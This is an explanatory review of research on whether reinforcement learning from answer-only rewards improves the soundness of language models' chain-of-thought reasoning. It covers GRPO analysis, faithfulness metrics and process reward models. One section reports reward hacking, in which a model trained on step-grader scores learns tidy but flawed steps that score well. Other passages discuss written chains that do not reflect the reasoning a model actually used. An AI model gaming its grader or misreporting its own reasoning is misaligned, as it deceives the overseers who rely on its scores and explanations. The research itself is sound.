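Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

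Here Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, so a correct attempt counts for more when correct attempts are rare. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

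### Why sound chains should gain

A reward based only on the final answer can still favour sound reasoning if sound reasoning reaches the correct answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this as a theorem about GRPO. In the paper, a chain of thought counts as correct only if it is both logically accurate and complete.

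Let p again be the share of chains that are sound, and α and β the chances that a sound and a flawed chain end in the correct answer. The average reward in a large group is then

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

A sound chain earns α on average, so its expected advantage is (α − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed chain: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second is negative. Training then makes sound chains more likely and flawed ones less likely on average, even though no one checks the steps.

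The push toward sound chains is strongest when they are rare. In the ideal case, where sound chains always reach the correct answer and flawed ones never do, the expected advantage of a sound chain is √((1 − p)/p). That is 3 when one chain in ten is sound and 0.33 when nine in ten are. Wen and colleagues also expect α to rise and β to fall during training, which would widen the gap and speed up the improvement. But the theorem doesn't establish this, and β could also rise, as with STaR.

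### What the average leaves out

A flawed chain can have a positive advantage even when sound chains do better on average. In the earlier five-option example, with p = 0.5, α = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the expected advantage is +0.76 for a sound chain and −0.76 for a flawed one. But any chain that reaches the correct answer gets +0.86, even if its reasoning is flawed, and a sound chain that ends in a wrong answer gets −1.16.

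The advantage of soundness also shrinks as β approaches α. With the other values unchanged, the expected advantage of a sound chain falls from 0.76 to 0.50 when β is 0.5, and to 0.09 when β is 0.9. The advantage is zero when flawed chains succeed as often as sound ones, and training favours flawed chains if they succeed more often. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this last case could arise if a model picked up a false belief before RLVR that happens to give correct answers, which training could then strengthen. They suggest human feedback or examples from other models as a remedy.

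A more basic limitation is that the derivation is not specific to soundness. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "flawed" with "long" and "short" and use the same argument to explain why chains grow longer during training. Training makes long chains more likely if they reach the correct answer more often than short ones. It does the same for any other feature that goes with correct answers, including a reliable shortcut.

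Suppose, as in the STaR example, that half the chains are sound, 40% are guesses, and 10% use an invalid shortcut that works as often as sound reasoning. The flawed chains together reach the correct answer only 35% of the time, so α is well above β and the theorem applies. But the shortcut and sound reasoning both succeed 95% of the time, against a group average of 65%, so both have an expected advantage of +0.63. The expected advantage of flawed chains as a whole is negative only because of the guesses.

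Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, carry the analysis down to single steps. In their simplified model, a chain is a sequence of choices among fixed operations, and only the final output earns a reward. Whether training strengthens a choice depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(correct answer | the model makes this choice) / P(correct answer | it makes another)

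Training strengthens the choice if ρ is above 1 and weakens it if ρ is below 1. If the correct choice has a large enough advantage at every step, the model provably learns the whole correct chain, and the number of updates needed grows with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, the model can settle on wrong steps.

Jo's reading problem, where the model subtracted in the wrong order and then lost the minus sign, shows how the advantage can disappear. If the model always drops minus signs at that point, both orders of subtraction lead to 4 hours, ρ is 1, and training does not tend to correct the subtraction.

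The ratio depends on the model as well as the problem. A weak model may write a correct step and then fail later so often that the step hardly improves its chance of reaching the right answer. Barzilai and colleagues prove that in some cases such a model settles on a wrong method even for a very simple problem. Their setting is much simpler than a real language model, but they identify the condition that matters, which is whether a correct step helps this particular model get the answer.

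### Counting only sound solutions

Researchers have mostly measured the effects of RLVR with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts gives the correct answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. They found that the trained model consistently does better with one attempt, but the original, or base, model overtakes it with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ways to reason.

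Wen and colleagues object that many of the base model's extra successes are correct answers from bad reasoning. They propose a stricter metric, CoT-Pass@K, which requires a correct chain as well as a correct answer. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K)

The fraction is the chance that K attempts drawn at random from the G include none of the D good ones. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula but counts every attempt with a correct answer. If three of ten attempts have the correct answer but only one of those three also has a correct chain, the pass rate for five attempts is 92% under ordinary pass@k and 50% under the stricter metric.

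They applied both metrics to Qwen2.5-32B and to DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model graded each chain three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the base model caught up with the trained model on the ordinary metric, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was widest on the 2025 problems, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data.

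The other tests gave weaker support. On two easier sets of competition problems, the trained model differed little from the base model, because the base model soon found good solutions too. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers didn't prepare it for Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers.

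One of the base model's solutions to a 2024 problem shows what the stricter metric excludes. Each corner of an octagon is red or blue at random, and the task is to find the chance that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place where a red one had been. The model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners, but the correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was correct. Three independent mistakes would be unlikely to cancel exactly, and this problem, unlike those from 2025, may have been in the training data.

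Yue and colleagues anticipated lucky answers, so they checked some chains by hand. They took the hardest questions each model could solve (those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts) and looked for at least one correct chain for each.

| Test | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 24 of 25 questions | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

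So the base model could usually find a valid solution, and its successes with many attempts were not all luck. But the check covers very few questions, and it doesn't measure the share of correct answers that came from flawed chains, because a question counts if even one of its chains is sound.

Lucky answers also can't explain why Yue and colleagues saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes another explanation, that RLVR pushes success rates towards 0% or 100%. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts falls from about 93% to 50%.

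RLVR can make sound chains more common even if it only changes how often a model writes chains it could already write, and the theorem predicts only that increase. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this more modest view for arithmetic, concluding that RLVR changes what the model is likely to write but not how it internally represents reasoning errors.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had a correct chain (1 minus the trace error). This share rose from the first training steps and kept rising, on both easy and hard questions, which is the best direct evidence that rewarding answers can improve the reasoning. But the improvement was slow. After 180 training steps, the model answered nearly all the easier training questions correctly, while a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.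 GRPO can do little to fix those, because a group in which every answer is correct produces no learning signal. On the hard questions, too, correct answers increased faster than correct chains.

An 8-billion-parameter grader will misjudge some chains, and grading each one three times doesn't remove the grader's consistent mistakes. Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand and got the same pattern whether they required one, two or three favourable verdicts. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one subject.

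### Does the model use what it writes?

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) asked whether the answer from a model trained with RLVR depends on its chain of thought, and whether the chain contains enough for someone else to reach the same answer.

Their first metric, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the chain off after each token and records how likely the model is to give its final answer at that point. If the chain has T tokens, pₖ is the probability of the answer after the first k of them, and p_T is the probability after the whole chain:

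CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS( Bernoulli(pₖ) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T) )

Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" with probability p. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A CIR near zero means that the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to write.

The second metric, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another model as a reader. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from chain t, which leaves t′. The reader, GPT-4o-mini, then works out an answer from t′ twice, once with the question q and once without it:

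SR(q, t) = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise

Here ŷ is the reader's answer. If the two answers match, the question added nothing not already in the chain. A chain can pass this test with steps missing, so a low score is a strong sign that the chain is vague.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with RLVR on 40 tasks from a collection of computer-generated puzzles. The tasks included ciphers, small sudokus, matrix operations and geometry. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

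Some chains shrank to almost nothing. The instructions included two markers for the model's reasoning, with the words "reasoning process here" between them as a placeholder. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, one model eventually wrote only that placeholder and its answer. On matrix problems, chains turned into general plans that named the operations without carrying them out, even as accuracy improved.

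To test whether the chains had contributed anything, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer without reasoning first. Compared with these models, training with reasoning lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average on tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, and raised it by 18 points on tasks where either score ended high. The chains therefore lost their content mainly on tasks the model could learn without them.

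### How to repair the chains

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and used a stronger model, o3-mini, to write clear worked solutions. They fine-tuned the small model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before. The figures below are approximate scores at the end of training.

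| Worked solutions before RLVR | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. So written steps could help on these tasks, but the model hadn't discovered useful ones through RLVR alone. This fits Barzilai and colleagues' analysis, in which training reinforces a correct step only if the model is already good enough to benefit from it.

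The second remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds one of the metrics to the reward, with a weight w:

reward = outcome reward + w · SR, or outcome reward + w · CIR

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either metric generally also raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR. On tasks where the model started near zero accuracy, the extra reward didn't reliably help the model find the answers, since the reward adds no information about how to solve them.

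Neither the SR reward nor the CIR reward measures whether the steps are true. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its chain, so Yu and colleagues also measured SR after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. CIR has a similar weakness that is harder to rule out. It rewards a model for staying uncertain until late in the chain, whether or not the steps justify the answer.

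### Why the results differ

Wen and colleagues measured whether the steps are correct, while Yu and colleagues measured whether the model uses them and whether a reader can follow them, so both studies could be right about the same model. On the triangle with sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model that relies on the false rule "hypotenuse = longer leg + 1" can score well on CIR and SR, because the steps produce the answer and anyone can follow them, but it fails CoT-Pass@K because the rule is false. A model that remembers the perimeter and then writes the correct calculation passes CoT-Pass@K but has a CIR near zero, because its answer doesn't depend on the calculation.

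The two studies also used different tasks. AIME problems are hard to solve without working through them step by step, so a good chain greatly improves the chance of a correct answer. On many of the puzzles, a good chain made no difference, so α was close to β and the theorem predicts little or no pressure towards better chains. When Yu and colleagues ran RLVR on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test, the result looked much more like Wen and colleagues'. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

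On the puzzles, both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved by less, SR fell on 63% of the tasks.

Model size may also matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version generally improved in SR, but its CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. Wen and colleagues' model had 32 billion parameters. However, larger models need written steps less on easy problems, so SR can rise without CIR rising.

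When a model answers questions from documents, the final answer may also depend little on the steps, because the model can often pick out the right phrase whatever else it writes. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that GRPO with only an outcome reward made small models more likely to write steps that the source text doesn't support, even in chains with correct answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a related failure in models that search for information before answering. After training on outcome rewards alone, their reasoning often didn't match what they had found or the answer they gave, even when that answer was correct. Both papers call this unfaithful reasoning, but here the term refers to a mismatch within the text, which a reader can detect without experiments on the model.

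### Discarding flawed attempts

If the reward can't separate sound attempts from lucky ones, a filter might do so before the model learns from them. Shu and colleagues, whose study supplied Jo's reading problem, built such a filter for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that scores attempts without comparing them within a group. The filter uses reference solutions whose reasoning people prefer.

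For each attempt, Shu and colleagues compute the gradient, the direction in which learning from it would move the model's parameters. They then take the dot product of this gradient and the one for the reference solutions, which is positive when the two point broadly the same way. The filter discards attempts with a negative dot product and gives more weight to those with a high one.

In one discarded attempt, the model had to find the cheapest of three salons. It added up the prices at one salon three times and answered that this salon was the cheapest. The answer was correct, so the attempt would have earned the full outcome reward even though the model never added up the prices at the other two.

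Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o check mathematics attempts with correct answers for false logic, nonsense and skipped steps, to see what the filter removed in general. Its labels matched human labels in 93 of 100 cases. The table adds the three kinds of flaw together.

| Model | Flawed share of discarded attempts | Flawed share of kept attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rho, 1B | 41% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 32% | 17% |
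| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 14% |
| Phi-3, 4B | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 29% | 12% |

Flaws were about twice as common in the discarded attempts as in the kept ones, so attempts with flawed reasoning were more likely to be discarded. But GPT-4o found no flaw in most of the discarded attempts, and many flawed attempts passed the filter. Most of the flaws were skipped steps. False logic appeared in 9% of the discarded attempts for the smallest model and about 2% for the three largest.

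Llama 3 was also more accurate after the filtered training, answering 68% of GSM8K attempts correctly, compared with 56% after ordinary PPO. Discarding attempts at random didn't produce the same benefit. This doesn't prove that removing flawed reasoning caused the gain, because the filter also removes redundant attempts and adds information from the reference solutions. The filter also needs good written solutions, which ordinary RLVR can do without.

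### What researchers at the laboratories say

Some researchers who build these models doubt that the incentive is strong enough. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team. When Quanta Magazine asked him whether reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains, he replied, "Maybe it will," but thought the chances were "not very high" (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

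His doubt is about faithfulness, so it doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' argument that RLVR improves correctness. The puzzle results support his doubt for tasks that a model can do without its chain of thought. On hard mathematics, the rise in CIR suggests that an outcome reward can at least make a model depend more on what it writes. But a chain of thought can affect the answer and still leave out other influences, such as a hint.

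Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI was more confident. He told Quanta Magazine that the model that solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released only a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private, so outsiders can't calculate CIR for these models or check their original steps, and the evidence on both sides of the RLVR dispute comes from much smaller open models.

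DeepSeek has changed the reward for mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learns to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them, with a second model grading the result. The paper presents this as a way past "the limitations of final-answer-based rewards", which can't assess a proof because they don't check the argument.

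## Does grading every step remove the problem?

A process reward is based on the individual steps of a chain of thought, so it can penalise a flawed chain even when the final answer is correct. How well this works depends on how well the grader, which may be a person, a model or a program, can recognise bad steps.

### DeepMind's comparison

The trace error comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper that compared STaR-style training with methods that supervise the steps. The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model and the school-level word problems of GSM8K. In the STaR-style version, the model started from five worked examples, wrote 96 chains for each training problem, and trained on every chain with the correct answer. The researchers ran five such rounds, without STaR's hints, and kept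 the best model. Another version trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as supervising the process because the model learns to imitate every step.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then took the most common answer or used a reward model, a second language model trained to score solutions, to choose one. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether each solution ended in the correct answer, while a process reward model is trained on human judgements of the steps.

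To measure the trace error, human raters looked for the first major mistake in each of 200 solutions with correct answers per system. A major mistake was a step that contains incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. In the ranges below, the lower figure includes only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the higher figure includes those in which either did.

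| What the model trained on | How it chose an answer | Trace error (range) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chains with correct answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) | 22.3% |
| Its own chains with correct answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Its own chains that the outcome reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
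| Human solutions | Process reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) | 14.1% |
| Human solutions, then its own steps that the process reward model scored highest | Process reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |
| Human solutions, then its own chains that the outcome reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |

The first two systems gave about the same share of wrong answers, but flawed chains were almost twice as common among the STaR-style model's correct answers as among the other system's. The best system reduced trace error to 3.4% and wrong answers to 12.7%. Its reward model had trained only on final answers, so these results don't clearly show an advantage for step labels. Its low trace error was also partly due to the human solutions it started from.

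The raters gave the same verdict on 87% of chains, but most chains were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. A difference such as 3.4% against 3.8% therefore means little, and even the ranges for the first two systems overlap. The gap between 19.8% and 3.4% is more convincing because the ranges for those figures do not overlap.

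Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen chains that a rater had marked as flawed, and they consider one of them correct. The rater had objected to a blank step before the answer. A clearer flaw appears in the solution to a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

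The most surprising result is that the outcome reward model's judgements matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched labels based on final answers only 77% of the time. The model was trained only on the second kind, with every step of a solution labelled by whether the final answer was right. The result is partly to be expected, because if a solution goes wrong in its fourth step, the model can't predict the mistake from the first step and rates that step as correct, as a person would. But the model also agreed more with the human labels at the last step, where the two kinds of label differ only when flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer.

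Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than checking the answer by working it out itself. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where incorrect steps may lead to the desired result more often. In the earlier notation, β is small on GSM8K, so a correct answer is good evidence of a sound chain.

Better steps also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. Withholding the 30% of answers that the process reward model scored lowest reduced wrong answers from the model trained on human solutions fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, and those from the STaR-style model threefold. But the systems with lower trace error were not clearly better at a new kind of problem. On pre-algebra questions from the harder MATH collection, every model got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no visible trend by type of supervision.

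### How a process reward model works

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines both kinds of reward model as probabilities. For a question q and a solution x with steps x₁, x₂ and so on:

outcome reward model: p = ORM(q, x)

process reward model: pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

Here p is the estimated chance that the final answer is correct, and pₜ is the estimated chance that step t is correct, given the question and the earlier steps.

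Developers can use the step scores to choose among finished solutions, to pick each step as the model writes, or as a reward in reinforcement learning. To compare whole solutions, they often multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. Ten steps that each score 0.9 have a product of about 0.35 and a minimum of 0.9, so multiplying favours short solutions. Under either rule, one mistakenly low score can cause a good solution to be rejected.

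For their process reward model, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and every step from there on as incorrect, even if the model then corrected the mistake. This gave 9,856 labels. The rule is reasonable for short solutions to school problems, but less so for the long chains of current models, which often include false starts. The labelling also takes skill. To qualify, candidates had to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 did.

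*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Lightman and colleagues, brought process reward models to wide attention. Its main comparison trained smaller reward models on a large process reward model's judgement of each step, its judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step judgements worked best at every amount of data. Whole-solution judgements also beat the answer check, whose main weakness, according to Lightman and colleagues, is that it accepts flawed solutions with correct answers. The project relied on PRM800K, a labour-intensive collection of human step labels. *StepWiser* (2025) describes labelling on that scale as generally infeasible for larger and more difficult datasets.

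### Estimating labels by sampling

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces the human labels with an automatic estimate. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) explains that a model continues the solution N times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Doing this for every step takes a lot of computation, so some methods look for the first bad step by repeatedly halving the part of the chain that could contain it, which takes about four checks for a chain of 16 steps.

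The score measures how often the model reaches the correct answer after a given step, so a false step can still score well. In the cafeteria problem, the first step should be 23 − 20 = 3. Suppose the model writes "23 − 20 = 4" instead, and the researchers sample eight continuations. In six, the model goes back to the numbers in the question and gives the correct answer, 9. In the other two, it adds 6 to 4 and answers 10. The false step scores 6/8, or 0.75, so a cut-off of one half labels it correct.

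Yee and colleagues observed silent corrections like this when they altered numbers in correct chains. Conversely, a correct step early in a hard problem can get a low score because the model usually fails later. Step labels made by sampling therefore share the weakness of the outcome reward.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels by how well the resulting reward models located mistakes. Human labels worked best, although there were the fewest of them, 264,000. A language model's judgements came second, with 860,000 examples, and sampled continuations came last, with even more. Sampling did relatively well on GSM8K, where few flawed chains reach the correct answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) also found that step annotations remain particularly important for locating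 mistakes, and that a reward model trained on automatic pseudo-labels did very badly.

### Finding the flaw behind a correct answer

These comparisons use *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test containing 3,400 solutions by 12 open models. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three out of at most five experts agreed, and discarded about 30%. A grader must identify the first incorrect step or state that there is none.

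The table shows how often a correct answer followed a flawed chain. It also includes results for two graders as listed in *GPRM* (2026).

| Source of problems | Correct answers with a flawed chain | Flawed chains where o1-mini found the first error | Sound chains o1-mini accepted | Flawed chains where Llama 3.3 70B found the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school level) | 3.5% | 88.9% | 97.9% | 72.5% |
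| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 83.5% | 95.1% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 80.2% | 95.6% | 31.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 28.2% |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The experts counted missing justifications as errors when they affected a solution's validity, so the standard was stricter than in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024 or earlier.

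ProcessBench's main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on flawed chains and its accuracy on sound ones, so a grader can't score well by accepting everything. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 and GPT-4o 61.9. A reward model trained on PRM800K reached 56.5, and one trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels reached 31.5. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that needs no step labels and scores 8 to 14 points higher than a prompted model, depending on the dataset. The o1-mini and GPT-4o scores date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current graders can do, although *GPRM* (November 2026) still uses them for comparison.

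F1 also pools flawed chains that end in a correct answer, the case that matters most here, with those that end in a wrong one. Only 521 of the 2,221 flawed chains in ProcessBench, or 23%, end in a correct answer. The other 77% end in a wrong answer, so a grader that solves the problem itself can tell that they contain a mistake, although it still has to find the step.

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as graders on their physics solutions. Without seeing an answer key, the best grader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, flagged 73% of all flawed solutions and accepted 96% of the clean ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 0.64 across all eight graders, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among solutions with correct answers, it was only 0.59, and telling the graders that the answer was correct raised it to just 0.60.

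Only 24 of those solutions were flawed, and most of the flaws were harmless. Graders without a key flagged the two chains that lacked a valid argument about 88% of the time. Serious flaws may therefore be easier to find, but two chains are too few to establish that.

An answer key can also mislead a grader. Yeadon and colleagues had Fable 5 grade flawed solutions with each solution's own wrong answer presented as the certified one. It flagged 19% of them, compared with 83% when it had no key. They also gave seven of the graders clean solutions with a wrong answer as the key. The share of these solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the new flags the grader blamed a step inside the argument instead of the conclusion. Faulty keys are a practical concern because 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no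 physical sense.

### When a model learns to please the grader

A grader's mistakes do more harm in training than in testing, because the model can learn to produce whatever the grader overrates. Some graders already give fluent reasoning too much credit, even when no model is being trained on their scores.

A model rewarded only for its step scores can learn to raise them without solving many more problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with the product of a process reward model's step scores as the only reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71.1% after GRPO on final answers. On a set of hard problems, its step scores rose quickly during training while the share of correct answers hardly moved. In one example, the model wrote a tidy sequence of numbered steps that scored well but contained a basic error.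 The 7-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy.

VeriGate still uses a learned step grader, but only when every attempt at a problem fails and GRPO alone would teach the model nothing. Each step receives the sum of its own score and all later scores in that attempt, and the method then compares this sum with the average for the problem:

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / σ

Here cᵢⱼ is the sum for step j of attempt i, c̄ is the average of these sums, and σ is their standard deviation. If a trick raises every sum by the same amount, subtracting the average cancels it. Training can still reward a trick that works in only some attempts.

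The method did not reduce accuracy. The smaller model solved 72.1% of GSM8K problems, and its score on the AMC competition rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Agrawal and colleagues checked the quality of the steps by scoring the solutions with a second reward model, which gave VeriGate 0.14 and the model trained only on step scores 0.03. That comparison leaves out ordinary GRPO, and both scores come from another learned grader.

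VeriGate also does little about reasoning inconsistency, because as soon as one attempt reaches the correct answer, the reward depends only on final answers.

### Checking steps with a program

A program that applies fixed rules is harder to fool than a learned grader, provided that it can read the steps. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first fine-tuned models to write in a fixed format so that a program could pick out each claim. In chess, these claims include what a move captures and how likely it is to win, and a chess engine supplies the correct values. In GSM8K, the program recalculates each equation and compares the final answer with the conclusion of the chain. The reward is

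R = R_form + R_acc + λ · Σₖ wₖrₖ

R_form rewards the format, and R_acc rewards the answer. Each rₖ is the score for one type of claim, and λ sets how much the claim scores count in total. During training, the weights wₖ shift towards the types of claim that the model still gets wrong.

| | After fine-tuning | After adding outcome rewards only | After adding outcome and claim rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
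| Chess: best move found | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Chess: move matches the model's own analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| GSM8K: correct answer | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| GSM8K: equations that are true | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| GSM8K: answer matches the chain's conclusion | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

The chess figures are for Qwen3-8B and the GSM8K figures for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Rewarding the claims greatly improved the steps without reducing accuracy. Without that reward, the models' answers agreed less often with their reasoning, and a Llama-based model's answers eventually contradicted its chess analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Kim and colleagues write that outcome rewards also degraded the arithmetic on GSM8K, but their figures show a slight improvement over the fine-tuned model.

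The 90.5% is the share of individual equations that are true. If errors were independent, about 67% of four-equation chains would have no false equations, up from 19% with outcome rewards only. The program also can't check whether an equation is the right one for the problem. Tyrion's chain would pass because 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12 are both true, and Jo's 60 − 90 = −30 would pass for the same reason.

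Comparing each step with a reference solution could catch such errors. Palandye, Glick and Kaul tried this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), using Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. Their step reward is the share of the model's steps whose results match the reference, with a penalty for chains that are much too long. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and, for 45 of them, judged whether the chains were logically well formed.

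| Reward | Correct answers | Well-formed chains |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 18 of 45 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 of 45 |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 27 of 45 |

According to the abstract, rewarding only the steps produced more valid reasoning as well as more correct answers, but by these figures the reasoning became less valid. The model wrote far too many steps, some of them repeated or contradictory, probably because each matching result was rewarded on its own. Adding a small reward for the final answer seems to have fixed this, while lowering accuracy by less than three percentage points. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, so the differences may not be reliable.

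Matching a reference also penalises valid steps that the reference doesn't contain. In the earlier van problem, for example, GPT-J's shortcut of halving all the bottles at once is correct but would earn little credit. Learned graders have a similar weakness. Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong process reward model gave low scores to many correct solutions to hard problems.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a reference by using Lean 4, a language whose software checks formal proofs. For each logic puzzle, the model argues separately that a statement is true, that it is false, and that the facts don't settle it. It also writes formal proofs for the first two, which Lean checks. Each argument then receives its own reward, which affects only that argument's text.

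Qwen3-8B averaged 93.7% on six logic tests with these rewards, compared with 92.7% after ordinary GRPO. It reached 96.5% when it could also revise failed proofs using Lean's error messages. The rewards didn't reduce accuracy, but they added little to it. Giving the model formal versions of the puzzles had already raised its score from 80.7% to 90%, and training with random rewards brought it to 91.9%.

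Chen and colleagues give evidence about the steps only for the proofs. The share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4% over several rounds of revision. This doesn't show whether the arguments in ordinary language became sounder, and a valid proof can still rest on a faulty translation of the puzzle.

### Sound steps that the model may not use

A step grader gives the same score to a sound chain that produced the answer and to an equally sound one that the model wrote to fit an answer it already had. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that written steps don't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning. A chain can also leave out a hint that influenced the answer without making any step false, so the grader has nothing to penalise.

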